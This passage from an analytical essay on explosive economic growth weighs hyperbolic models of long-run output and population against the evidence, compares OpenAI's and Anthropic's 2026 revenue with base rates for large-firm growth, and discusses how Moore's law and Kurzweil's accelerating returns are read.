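If B = 0.5 and output is growing at 3 percent a year today, output becomes infinite after 1 / (0.5 × 0.03) = 66.7 years. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, and each later one takes 0.71 times as long as the one before (13.8 years, then 9.8, then 6.9), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. After 33 years, output is four times today's and growing at 6 percent a year. After 60 years, it is a hundred times today's and growing at 30 percent a year, the threshold of explosive growth. Steady growth of 3 percent would multiply output by about six over the same 60 years.

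Mathematically, any B above zero makes output infinite at some finite date, with growth passing 10 and then 30 percent on the way. Output cannot actually become infinite, and nobody in this debate thinks it will. The dispute is therefore about whether B really has been above zero, and whether a single value held for all of history.

### Two fits to population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted the constants of the hyperbolic curve by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. The fit put B at almost exactly 1 and the date of infinite population at late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The typical gap between curve and data was only 7 percent, over a period in which population grew more than tenfold. They argued that people, unlike fruit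 flies in a milk bottle, communicate, so a larger population can be better at dealing with nature and not just more crowded. They thought the forecast fairly safe because it reached only 4 percent beyond the period of their data, but on a hyperbolic curve population doubles infinitely many times in those last years.

About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date came, but the curve's failure had taken a long time to show. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. Yet population growth had peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, and in the 1980s it was 1.8 percent, below the 2.4 percent the curve required. The totals still matched because population had been above the curve earlier, and a shortfall in growth takes decades to add up. By 2020 the curve stood at 27 billion and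 the real population was below 8 billion. A hyperbola can evidently keep fitting the level for a generation after the process behind it has stopped, so a good fit to the level is weak evidence about the next few decades.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, extended the record back a million years and explained the curve in economic terms: more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. He also tested it more strictly by trying to explain the growth rate in each period from the population at its start. Roodman reports two of Kremer's estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22, the second from data that stop in 1960, before fertility fell across the world. Both estimates imply that the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

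Kremer had a second piece of evidence, which depends less on the exact shape of the long series. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia, and their inhabitants could no longer learn from each other. Technology and population then grew faster in the regions that started with more people. The comparison uses only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals, but it is good evidence that a larger population helped. Kremer never claimed that the acceleration would continue, and the fuller version of his model lets population growth fall once incomes are high, as it did.

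### Roodman's model with random shocks

Shocks have lasting effects, so a curve with errors scattered around it describes history poorly. If an epidemic delays an invention by a thousand years, everything that depends on the invention comes later too. Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy with Davidson, lets random shocks enter the growth process at every moment, so his model produces a range of possible histories. He fits it to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950, and picks the constants that make the observations most probable, each given the one before.

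Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In half of the simulations that start from 2019 output, output reaches infinity by 2047, and the probability that it never does is about one in 10^69. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson translates this into a 50 percent chance that growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2043.

Errors in the ancient figures hardly affect the date. It stays between 2043 and 2050 even if all of them are too high, or all too low, by the full margin of error. Adding the first million years and annual data after 1950 moves it to 2060. A more serious problem is that the model overestimates recent growth. By the formula derived above, an economy with B at 0.55 that grows by 3 percent a year reaches infinity after 61 years, or in about 2080 counting from 2019. To reach infinity by 2047, as the fitted model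 predicts, it would already have to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year, roughly twice the world's actual rate. These figures are approximate because the calculation ignores the shocks.

Roodman documents the miss himself by ranking each observation within the range the model predicts for it from the previous one. The ranks climb through 1820, 1870 and 1913, when growth was faster than the model predicts, and from 1960 every observation ranks lower than the last. The pattern is stronger when he fits the model at each date using only the data available by then. Given this, the one in 10^69 shows how unlikely slow growth would be if the equation is right, and shouldn't be taken as a real-world probability.

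The model does much worse on income per person, which is what the 2 percent record measures. When Roodman fits it to world income per person, or to income in France as a stand-in for the frontier, the typical simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BC. Income per person stayed almost flat for so long, and then rose so suddenly, that a single smooth growth law cannot produce both.

Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the model leaves out something that matters at high growth rates, possibly natural resources. In a simulation where production uses them up, output takes off as before and then falls to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable, in both directions, than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. That seems a fair reading, though it is less specific than a prediction of infinite output in 2047.

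### Steady acceleration or a few breaks

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits two million years of world output with three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry) rather than a hyperbola. Each mode had a constant growth rate and gradually gave way to the next. A mode multiplied world output by a few hundred before it was replaced, and the next mode grew about a hundred times faster. World output has grown roughly 150-fold since 1750, so on this pattern the industrial mode is late in its course. Hanson says the figures weakly suggest that another mode could begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. The evidence is weak because three modes give only two transitions from which to generalise.

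In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the data fit a few distinct breaks at least as well as continuous acceleration. Growth had different sources in different eras. Foragers who moved camp could not accumulate much capital, whereas farmers could clear land, breed better crops and keep draught animals. Industrial economies added fossil fuels, mass schooling and organised research. When he fits the hyperbolic equation only to population before 1700, his estimate of B lies anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth.

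Kremer's population table shows why the early data are inconclusive. Population grew by 0.08 percent a year between 4000 BC and the year 1, and by 0.06 percent a year between the year 1 and 1500, although the population was typically about eight times as large in the second period. If B had been 1, growth should have been about eight times as fast. The big increases in the growth rate came earlier, as farming spread, and after 1500.

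The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who debated the post with Garfinkel, prefers to compare dates that are far apart. World output grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that pace for the previous ten thousand years, it would have risen 13,000-fold, which nobody believes (De Long's figures give a factor of 50). So growth must have been faster after the year 1 than on average before it. But Christiano also calculates that if the figure for the year 1 is wrong and output only doubled by 1500, the same method gives a factor of 100 for the earlier period, which is not far from De Long's. An error that historians regard as quite possible would therefore remove most of the evidence. His comparison also combines the farming millennia with the much slower ones before them, so a single jump when farming spread could explain the difference in growth rates.

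In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman concedes that his model, given data only up to 1700, assigns a probability of about one in ten to output as high as that of 1820, and that the accelerations may have come in episodes. His main objection is that people who argue for breaks between eras of growth have not written down a statistical model that the data could contradict. An account with three eras and a separate explanation for each will fit almost any history.

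Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) does offer such a model for total factor productivity. He finds that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between those increases, the percentage growth rate slowly declines. If that is right, an observer between two increases would see growth slowing and have no warning of the next increase.

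Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that it matters less than one might think whether past growth accelerated smoothly or jumped from one mode to another. If it jumped, it could jump again, and Hanson's version of the future is as dramatic as Roodman's. Karnofsky's case for explosive growth from AI also rests on growth theory, which doesn't depend on the pattern of ancient growth. He grants that his case would be somewhat weaker without the smooth acceleration.

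This is a good reason not to treat 3 percent growth as permanent. It is less useful for forecasting because, unlike a smooth curve, a series of breaks doesn't imply a date for faster growth. Christiano suggests treating each doubling of output as a new chance of acceleration. World output has doubled about sixteen times since 10,000 BC, with two great accelerations, so the chance would be about one in eight per doubling. Three more doublings this century would then bring the chance of another acceleration by 2100 to about one in three. Two accelerations are very little evidence for that estimate, which also leaves open whether growth would rise to 5 percent or to 50.

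### Growth per doubling

Counting in doublings also gives a cleaner test of the hyperbolic model. If B is 0.55, every doubling of output should raise the growth rate by 46 percent, however many years it takes. Vinding plots growth this way, using De Long's figures before 1960 and the World Bank's after that. The growth rate rises through most of the series, peaks in the twentieth century and then declines to 2.65 percent a year for 2015 to 2022. He takes the decline as evidence that the long acceleration is over.

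De Long's table gives a similar sequence up to 2000, with dates interpolated between his benchmark years. The last row uses Roodman's figures.

| Period in which world output doubled | Years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1638–1787 | 148 | 0.5% |
| 1787–1871 | 84 | 0.8% |
| 1871–1910 | 39 | 1.8% |
| 1910–1945 | 35 | 2.0% |
| 1945–1962 | 17 | 4.1% |
| 1962–1979 | 16 | 4.4% |
| 1979–2000 | 21 | 3.3% |
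| 2000–2019 | 19 | 3.7% |

World output has grown almost eightfold since the early 1960s, which is nearly three doublings. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have about tripled, to well over 10 percent, but it has fallen. This is the strongest evidence in the long series that growth no longer follows a hyperbola. Earlier pauses lasted longer (De Long's estimates show no growth between the years 1 and 400), but output did not double during them, so a law that ties growth to the level of output would not have predicted acceleration.

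It is less clear whether growth is still slowing. The World Bank's standard measure of world output converts each country's output to dollars at market exchange rates. Roodman's series uses purchasing power, which gives China and India more weight, and in it the latest doubling was slightly quicker than the one before. Growth peaked in the 1950s and 1960s, when population growth was at its highest and Western Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States. The slowdown that followed is therefore fairly weak evidence about how fast the most advanced economies can grow.

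The long series is most useful for showing that a growth rate can last for centuries and still change, so rates of 2 or 3 percent need not continue. World output grew by about 0.1 percent a year on average between the year 1 and 1700. A statistician in 1700 who extrapolated from those figures would have had a record more than ten times as long as the American one, but would have underestimated the twentieth century's growth rate by a factor of thirty.

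But a forecaster who predicted in each of those seventeen centuries that growth was about to take off would have been wrong nearly every time. The totals show that growth rose but not why, so we can't use them to tell whether another rise is due. DeLong himself, in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), places the great rupture in the long nineteenth century and thinks people may never again see such profound change happen so quickly.

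## What the growth of large firms shows

World output is the combined work of millions of firms, a few of which grow far faster than the total. Company accounts are much better evidence than estimates of ancient populations, because auditors check them and there are thousands of companies to compare. Researchers usually find that very large firms rarely double their sales in a year, which makes the revenue plans of AI companies, and perhaps forecasts of explosive growth, look implausible. But in 2026, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic grew much faster than this record would suggest.

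### How growth varies with size

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size. Under Gibrat's law, next year's sales equal this year's sales multiplied by 1 + g, where g is a random growth rate with the same distribution for every firm. A company with sales of $50 billion is as likely to double them in a year as one with sales of $50 million.

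Gibrat's law fits some industries better than others. Resende (2012) reports that studies of manufacturing often find slower growth in larger and older firms. Audretsch, Klomp and colleagues (2004) found in *Gibrat's Law* that growth was mostly independent of size among Dutch hospitality firms, but most hotels and cafés are much smaller than the companies discussed here.

The best-known figures on the growth of large firms come from *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016). It takes the thousand most valuable listed companies in the world in each year from 1950 to 2015, groups them by sales (in 2015 dollars), and calculates how fast their sales then grew after inflation. The table shows some of the groups.

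| Sales at the start | Median growth per year, over three years | Spread (standard deviation) | Share growing over 45% in one year | Share averaging over 45% for three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 325 million | 11.7% | 40.0% | 15.1% | 11.3% |
| 1.25 to 2 billion | 6.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 2.3% |
| 4.5 to 7 billion | 4.4% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Over 25 billion | 2.2% | 10.9% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
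| Over 50 billion | 1.5% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 0% |

Of the 2,152 three-year periods that began with sales above 50 billion dollars, none averaged growth above 45 percent a year. Of the 1,099 such ten-year periods, none averaged more than 20 percent. The choice of sample explains part of the contrast with small firms. A company with sales below 325 million dollars can be among the world's thousand most valuable only if investors expect it to grow, so the top row describes unusually promising small firms. The periods also overlap, and they include only companies that survived to the end.

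The spread narrows with size partly because large companies usually sell many products, and good years for some offset bad years for others. If a large firm behaved like a hundred unrelated small ones, its spread would be a tenth of theirs, or 4 percent. The actual spread is nearly 11 percent, and it hardly falls once sales pass about 3 billion dollars. So large firms are less diversified than they look, and one that depends on a single product may have almost nothing to soften a sudden fall in demand or limit a sudden rise.

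Fast growth also fades. The correlation between a firm's growth in one year and the next is 0.30, so if a firm beats the average by 50 percentage points this year, the best simple guess is a lead of about 15 points next year. The correlation between one three-year period and the next is only 0.17. One likely reason is competition, which Chan et al. (2003) expect to slow companies whose profits have grown unusually fast.

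Mauboussin and colleagues apply their table to Tesla. In 2015 its chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to raise sales by 50 percent a year for a decade, from about 6 billion dollars to about 346 billion. No company of Tesla's size had managed even 35 percent, and only 0.2 percent had managed more than 30. Tesla sold about 95 billion dollars' worth in 2025, so anyone who rejected the target because of the base rate was right. But Tesla's sales grew by about 32 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, faster than those of almost any company in its class. A forecaster who expected the median growth of 3.7 percent would have predicted sales of about 12 billion dollars after adding inflation. That is roughly an eighth of the actual figure, whereas Musk's target was less than four times the actual figure.

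### The search for precedents

OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and projected about $100 billion for 2028. In *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (October 2025), Epoch AI looked for American companies whose revenue had grown similarly in the past fifty years, excluding growth that came mainly from mergers.

OpenAI's growth up to then had precedents. Google (2002 to 2005), Uber (2014 to 2017), the gas exporter Cheniere Energy (2015 to 2018) and the vaccine maker Moderna, whose sales jumped in 2021 because of the pandemic, had all gone from less than $1 billion in annual sales to more than $10 billion in three years. Only Moderna grew clearly faster than OpenAI. Google later reached $100 billion, but none of the others has passed $40 billion.

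The next step, from about 10 billion dollars in annual revenue to about 100 billion, took much longer. Epoch AI found seven American companies that made it within a decade. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. Revenue at the median company grew by a factor of 1.3 a year. Outside the United States, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took five years. OpenAI planned to take three, multiplying its revenue by 2.3 in the first year, 2 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

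Firms with sales above 10 billion dollars doubled them in a single year almost as rarely. Nvidia did so two years in a row, starting from about 28 billion, when demand for AI chips took off. Gilead Sciences went from 11 to 25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere from 16 to 33 billion in 2022, when gas prices rose. Sales at Gilead and Cheniere then levelled off and fell. In each case demand for one product surged, which also describes the AI companies fairly well. That makes their growth less surprising than the averages suggest, and a later fall in sales more likely.

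Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI could "probably not" meet its plan, at least judging by historical precedent. The strongest reason to think it could was that its revenue was still tripling every year, so it could reach 100 billion dollars even if growth slowed. Large companies have also been growing faster. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, going from 1 billion to 100 billion dollars in annual revenue took Microsoft 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14 and ByteDance 6, although inflation and a larger world economy have made each milestone easier to reach.

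Epoch AI's list may be incomplete, because Epoch had no full database of company revenues and relied largely on asking three AI models for examples, then checking some of them by hand. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) used a full database of listed American companies from 1950 to 2024 and also found no precedent for OpenAI's planned growth. At the time, OpenAI planned to grow its revenue from 3.7 billion dollars in 2024 to 145 billion in 2029, or 108 percent a year. Companies that started with sales of 2 to 5 billion grew by an average of 7 percent a year, based on 18,897 five-year periods from 2,229 companies. Growing from 13 billion in 2025 to a target of 200 billion in 2030 would require 73 percent a year, which no company with initial sales of 6.5 billion or more had ever achieved for five years.

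Rules of thumb like Laplace's give a small chance even to something that has never happened, in this case less than a tenth of one percent. That estimate is for a typical company of OpenAI's size. But OpenAI had just more than tripled its sales in a year, and a comparison group limited to companies of its size that had done the same would be almost empty. Mauboussin and Callahan say that base rates can change as the world does, and that such growth, along with ChatGPT's record-breaking spread (100 million users in two months), should raise the estimate, though they don't say by how much.

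### Revenue in 2026

Anthropic's figures come from a filing with the US securities regulator, because it had to disclose its accounts before selling shares to the public. OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and has postponed its listing until 2027. Its figures come from press reports citing people who know its finances.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic (billions of dollars) | OpenAI (billions of dollars) | Together | Growth on the previous quarter |
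|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 | |
| Second | 11.6 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Third | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 | 48% |

Anthropic's first-quarter figure comes from the newsletter Understanding AI, and its next two come from Financial Express, which took them from the filing. OpenAI's first two quarterly figures come from Sacra's company profile, *OpenAI*, and its third comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

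*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Growth of 47 percent a quarter still multiplies revenue by about 4.7 in a year. One more such quarter would bring quarterly sales to 25 billion dollars, or 100 billion a year if they then stayed flat. Anthropic could therefore pass 100 billion in annual revenue in 2027, two years after it booked 4.6 billion. The fastest American company on Epoch AI's list took seven years to reach 100 billion from about 10 billion.

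Most of the increase came from customers who pay by use. According to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), usage revenue rose by 24.2 billion dollars in the first nine months compared with a year earlier, and subscription revenue by 6.5 billion. Customers Anthropic already had a year ago now spend about nine times as much. Spending by existing customers can grow quickly because nobody has to find new buyers, but those customers can cut their usage just as quickly. Five customers supplied about a quarter of nine-month revenue. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about 600 million dollars. Without them, growth would have been about 52 percent.

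OpenAI is ahead of the plan that Epoch AI doubted, which required about 30 billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It had 22.4 billion after nine months, and another quarter like the third would take it past 32 billion. Nine months of results don't yet refute the base rates, which covered three and five years. But OpenAI is a fairer test than Anthropic's success, because Epoch AI and Mauboussin and Callahan had singled it out beforehand. Among thousands of companies, some firm will always be setting a record, so a success chosen afterward is weaker evidence.

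Extrapolating past revenue growth has so far been more accurate than more cautious forecasts. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and found that OpenAI's was growing 3.4 times a year and Anthropic's 10 times, or 7 times using only data from after July 2025. The companies themselves expected less growth in 2026, with OpenAI reportedly budgeting for 2.2 times and Anthropic for at most 4 times. Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 were already seven times its total for 2025.

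### Run rates and bookkeeping

Most reports of AI revenue quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often one month's sales times twelve. Suppose a company's sales are 1 billion dollars in January and grow by 10 percent a month. By December its run rate is 34 billion, but it has booked only 21 billion over the year, so comparing a run rate with booked revenue is misleading. Semafor reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's run rate of about 25 billion dollars implied growth of only 19 percent for the year, after 21 billion in 2025. The 21 billion was probably also a run rate, since OpenAI had expected to book about 13 billion. By September the run rate was almost 50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*.

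Run rates are useful because they are recent. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) estimate that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and grown more than fourfold in 2025, so growth sped up as the companies got larger, whereas the base-rate tables show growth slowing with size. They add that growth may have slowed within 2026, since the total nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

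Anthropic's reported run rate suggests a sharper slowdown than the quarterly totals do. Sources told Reuters that it had passed 65 billion dollars in July. If that was July's revenue times twelve, Anthropic's revenue was about 5.4 billion in July and must have averaged 5.8 billion a month in August and September to reach its total for the quarter. That is growth of about 4 percent a month, which compounds to 66 percent a year rather than a 4.7-fold increase. If the run rate was instead based on the last days of July, the slowdown was milder, and how sharp it was will be clear only from the fourth-quarter results.

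The two companies also count sales through partners differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays 100 dollars for an AI service through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Anthropic records the full 100 dollars as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service.

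This helps explain why newspapers reported a run rate of 70 billion dollars for OpenAI in September and corrected it to 50 billion in October. Mills says the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* adds that investors had applied 70 percent growth to an earlier figure of 40 billion.

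The effect is smaller for Anthropic, which pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of the revenue it earns through them. Those partners accounted for half of its revenue last year. If both shares still hold, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8 percent. A total like 105 billion dollars therefore combines revenue counted in two different ways. Its growth rate is more reliable than its level, because each company's method distorts growth only when the share of sales made through partners changes.

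### From firms to economies

Unlike a whole economy, a company can grow by taking customers from its rivals. *A rising tide lifts all boats* distinguishes between growth that comes from a firm gaining share in existing markets and growth that comes from those markets expanding. Only market expansion can add to the economy's total output. In the third quarter, OpenAI's growth rose to nearly 50 percent while Anthropic's fell, after OpenAI had released new models and cut prices. Some of OpenAI's new sales would probably otherwise have gone to Anthropic, so the two companies' combined growth is a better guide to AI's economic effect than either company's own.

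Revenue also differs from value added, which GDP measures. A firm's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other firms to produce what it sells. Adding up the sales of Anthropic, the cloud provider that rents it computers and the chipmaker would count the same dollar three times. Based on the increase that Anthropic disclosed, its compute and infrastructure expenses were about 18.8 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, or 57 percent of revenue. If it bought all of this from other companies, its value added was at most about 14.4 billion dollars.

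The same applies to Anthropic's customers. Suppose an insurer pays a million dollars for AI, spends a million less on staff and handles the same number of claims. The AI company has grown without adding to the economy's output. GDP rises only if the former staff produce something elsewhere, or if the insurer produces more. Revenue can also understate the benefit, since many buyers would pay more than they do. One estimate that Epoch AI cites puts this extra benefit at about ten times revenue, but little of it would appear in GDP.

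A company can hire people others have trained, rent computers others have built and borrow money others have saved. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Its workforce had grown by about 170 percent in a year and its revenue by about 1,200 percent, so a shortage of staff did not hold it back. But it had also committed to spending 895 billion dollars, nearly all of it on computing. The world economy has no outside suppliers, so it has to build any additional computers it needs.

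The growth of the fastest companies is too optimistic a guide to how fast an economy could grow, but the slow growth of ordinary large companies may be too pessimistic. A firm with 60 percent of its market cannot double its sales unless the market grows, whereas an economy's output is also its income, so people who produce more can buy more. Growth slows as firms get larger, even when they reinvest heavily in improving themselves, partly because they run out of customers.

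The base rates also come from economies that grew slowly. American GDP grew by 3.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2015, and Mauboussin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between annual GDP growth and the median company's sales growth that year. If output grew by 20 percent a year, the typical company would presumably grow at a similar rate, and large firms that doubled in a year would be less unusual. The record of firms is therefore not evidence against explosive growth that is independent of the history of GDP.

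### A sector that triples every year

A small sector can grow very fast without affecting the economy much, but not for long. You and Bye point out that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. The table shows the calculation, starting from AI revenue of $105 billion in August 2026 and a world economy of $110 trillion.

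| Years from August 2026 | AI revenue (trillions of dollars) | Share of today's world output | Increase during the year, as a share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 8.5 | 7.7% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 25.5 | 23% | 15% |
| 6 | 76.5 | 70% | 46% |

The last column gives a rough upper limit on what the sector could add to world growth, assuming every dollar of its revenue is new value added. For the first two years it is less than a percentage point a year, which is within the normal variation in GDP growth. By the fourth year it is larger than today's total world growth, and in the sixth it passes 30 percent. A forecaster who waited for AI to have a clear effect on world output would get about two years' notice of growth above 10 percent. The lack of any effect on GDP today is therefore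 weak evidence against rapid growth later.

You and Bye conclude that within six years, either AI revenue will stop growing at this rate or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. This is hard to dispute, but revenue could level off at 1 trillion dollars or at 20 trillion, and a reshaped economy need not grow fast. AI companies could collect several trillion dollars a year for work that people used to do, which would move income from workers to the owners of AI while total output rose only modestly. Output would grow explosively only if AI added to production on that scale, which would require displaced workers to find other work or AI to produce much more than they did.

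When growth might slow depends on what caused the recent burst. A new product often spreads along an S-curve, slowly among early users, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. You and Bye suggest that AI revenue may be a stack of such curves, each starting when models become good enough for a new kind of work. OpenAI earned 28 million dollars in 2022 and reached a run rate of 1 billion dollars in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Growth then slowed to a tripling each year. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, became good enough to start another curve late in 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. If You and Bye are right, growth will slow again as programmers finish adopting these agents. It will then depend on whether models soon become good enough for another kind of work, perhaps large projects or office work outside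 programming.

The alternative is that frontier AI does not mature as other technologies have, because a system that can learn any kind of work always has new markets to enter. Each year without a slowdown would then be further evidence that AI is on course to automate the whole economy. It is hard to tell from revenue figures which of these views is right, because two or three overlapping S-curves look like a steady exponential until the last one starts to flatten.

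Combined revenue grew by 48 percent in the third quarter, down from 76 percent in the second. This could mean that the growth curve for coding is starting to flatten. But growth of 48 percent a quarter multiplies revenue by about 4.7 in a year, which is close to the growth of the combined run rate in 2025, so the second quarter may have been unusually good. OpenAI has told investors to expect a run rate of 70 billion dollars by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, and Reuters' sources expect 100 billion for Anthropic. The combined run rate would then be 170 billion dollars, 62 percent more than in August.

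A combined run rate above 300 billion dollars by August 2027 would extend the tripling by another year. If that happened, You and Bye think AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stopped improving that month, because more people would learn to use them. A trillion dollars is a little under 1 percent of today's world output. An industry could reach that size in a few years, faster than any before it, while the world economy kept growing at about 3 percent.

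## How Moore's law is read

AI companies spend a large part of what they earn on computers, and computers have improved faster and for longer than any firm has grown. The number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations) on the best chips doubled every two years, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, according to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022).

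Some people take Moore's law as proof that technology accelerates on its own, while others point out that each doubling has needed more engineers than the last. The most dramatic forecasts are about what would happen if programs running on the chips did the engineers' work.

### What Moore predicted

Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, first described the trend in terms of cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he asked how many components (transistors, resistors and the like) a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of packaging over more of them, but a chip with too many will often have a fault and have to be thrown away. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected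 it to reach 65,000 by 1975, though he was less sure of the rate over the longer term.

The forecast was right, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) Moore explained why. Since 1959 the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. The best designs already wasted so little that he expected better design to add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980.

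Of the 16 doublings between 1959 and 1975, nearly seven came from cleverness. The other nine work out to one doubling every 1.7 years, which is close to Moore's new estimate. The Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits* adds that his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. So the trend that people now cite as a law of constant growth had already slowed by about half once, when one of its causes ran out. Moore predicted the slowdown by separating the causes of growth, since the curve was still straight and showed no sign of it.

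More transistors do not always mean more speed. For decades, smaller transistors also switched faster, and clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second) rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. It levelled off soon afterwards at around 3.5 billion because faster chips would have overheated. Manufacturers have since used the extra transistors mostly to put more processors on a chip, which speeds up only work that programmers can divide among them.

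Another measure, computing per dollar, is the number of calculations per second that a buyer gets for a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation. It depends on manufacturing costs and prices as well as on design. It also has a much longer history, because people were buying calculating machines before the transistor was invented.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil regards computing per dollar as the basic measure. In a contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that computing per dollar took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year by 2004. He explains that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, which raises the growth rate. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) found a similar acceleration in the speed of calculating machines. Their speed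 rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years.

Kurzweil used this trend to date what he calls the singularity, when people merge with machines far more intelligent than themselves, to 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation and finds that it rests largely on extrapolating hardware trends and guessing how much computing it would take to transform society.

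The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), objects that every natural process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. He reads Kurzweil's own curve as leaving room for only about ten times the growth already achieved. Kurzweil's reply, printed with the chapter, accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes as far as they could, then turned to transistors and later to integrated circuits. He counts five such technologies and expects three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. He estimates from the physics of computation that computing per dollar can still improve by a factor of trillions. A trillionfold improvement is 40 doublings, so even at one doubling a year the limit would be 40 years away.

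Modis thinks the chain of S-curves must itself bend into a larger S-curve. The curve so far doesn't show whether this is true, because it would look the same today either way. Five technologies are also a small sample for predicting a sixth.

Kurzweil's more specific numbers are easier to check, and the recent ones are too high. AI Impacts reconstructs his projection as a thousand dollars buying 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, cost roughly 30,000 dollars and performed about 10^15 operations per second, so a thousand dollars bought about 3 × 10^13. Reaching 10^17 would take between eleven and twelve doublings in about ten years, and hardware has not been improving nearly that fast.

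Kurzweil's reply to Modis also weakens the link between the law of accelerating returns and economic growth. Modis had cited the slowdown in American GDP, and Kurzweil answered that GDP is not an information technology and has nothing to do with his thesis. If so, the law by itself implies nothing about GDP, and someone could accept every point on Kurzweil's chart and still expect 2 percent growth.

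The chart also doesn't show that computing improves on its own. The feedback Kurzweil describes depends on people choosing to spend more on better computers, so it would weaken if they chose not to. A curve of computing per dollar over time leaves out how much they spent to keep the improvement going.

### What each doubling costs

Bloom and colleagues set out to measure that spending. They added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world, then divided by the wages of highly educated workers to get research effort. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung do many other kinds of research, so the study used the share of their patents that concerned semiconductors to estimate how much of their spending to count. For the results of all this research, it simply assumed that Moore's law held steadily, with transistor counts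 doubling every two years. (That is growth of 41 percent from one year to the next, or 35 percent a year with continuous compounding, the form the study uses.)

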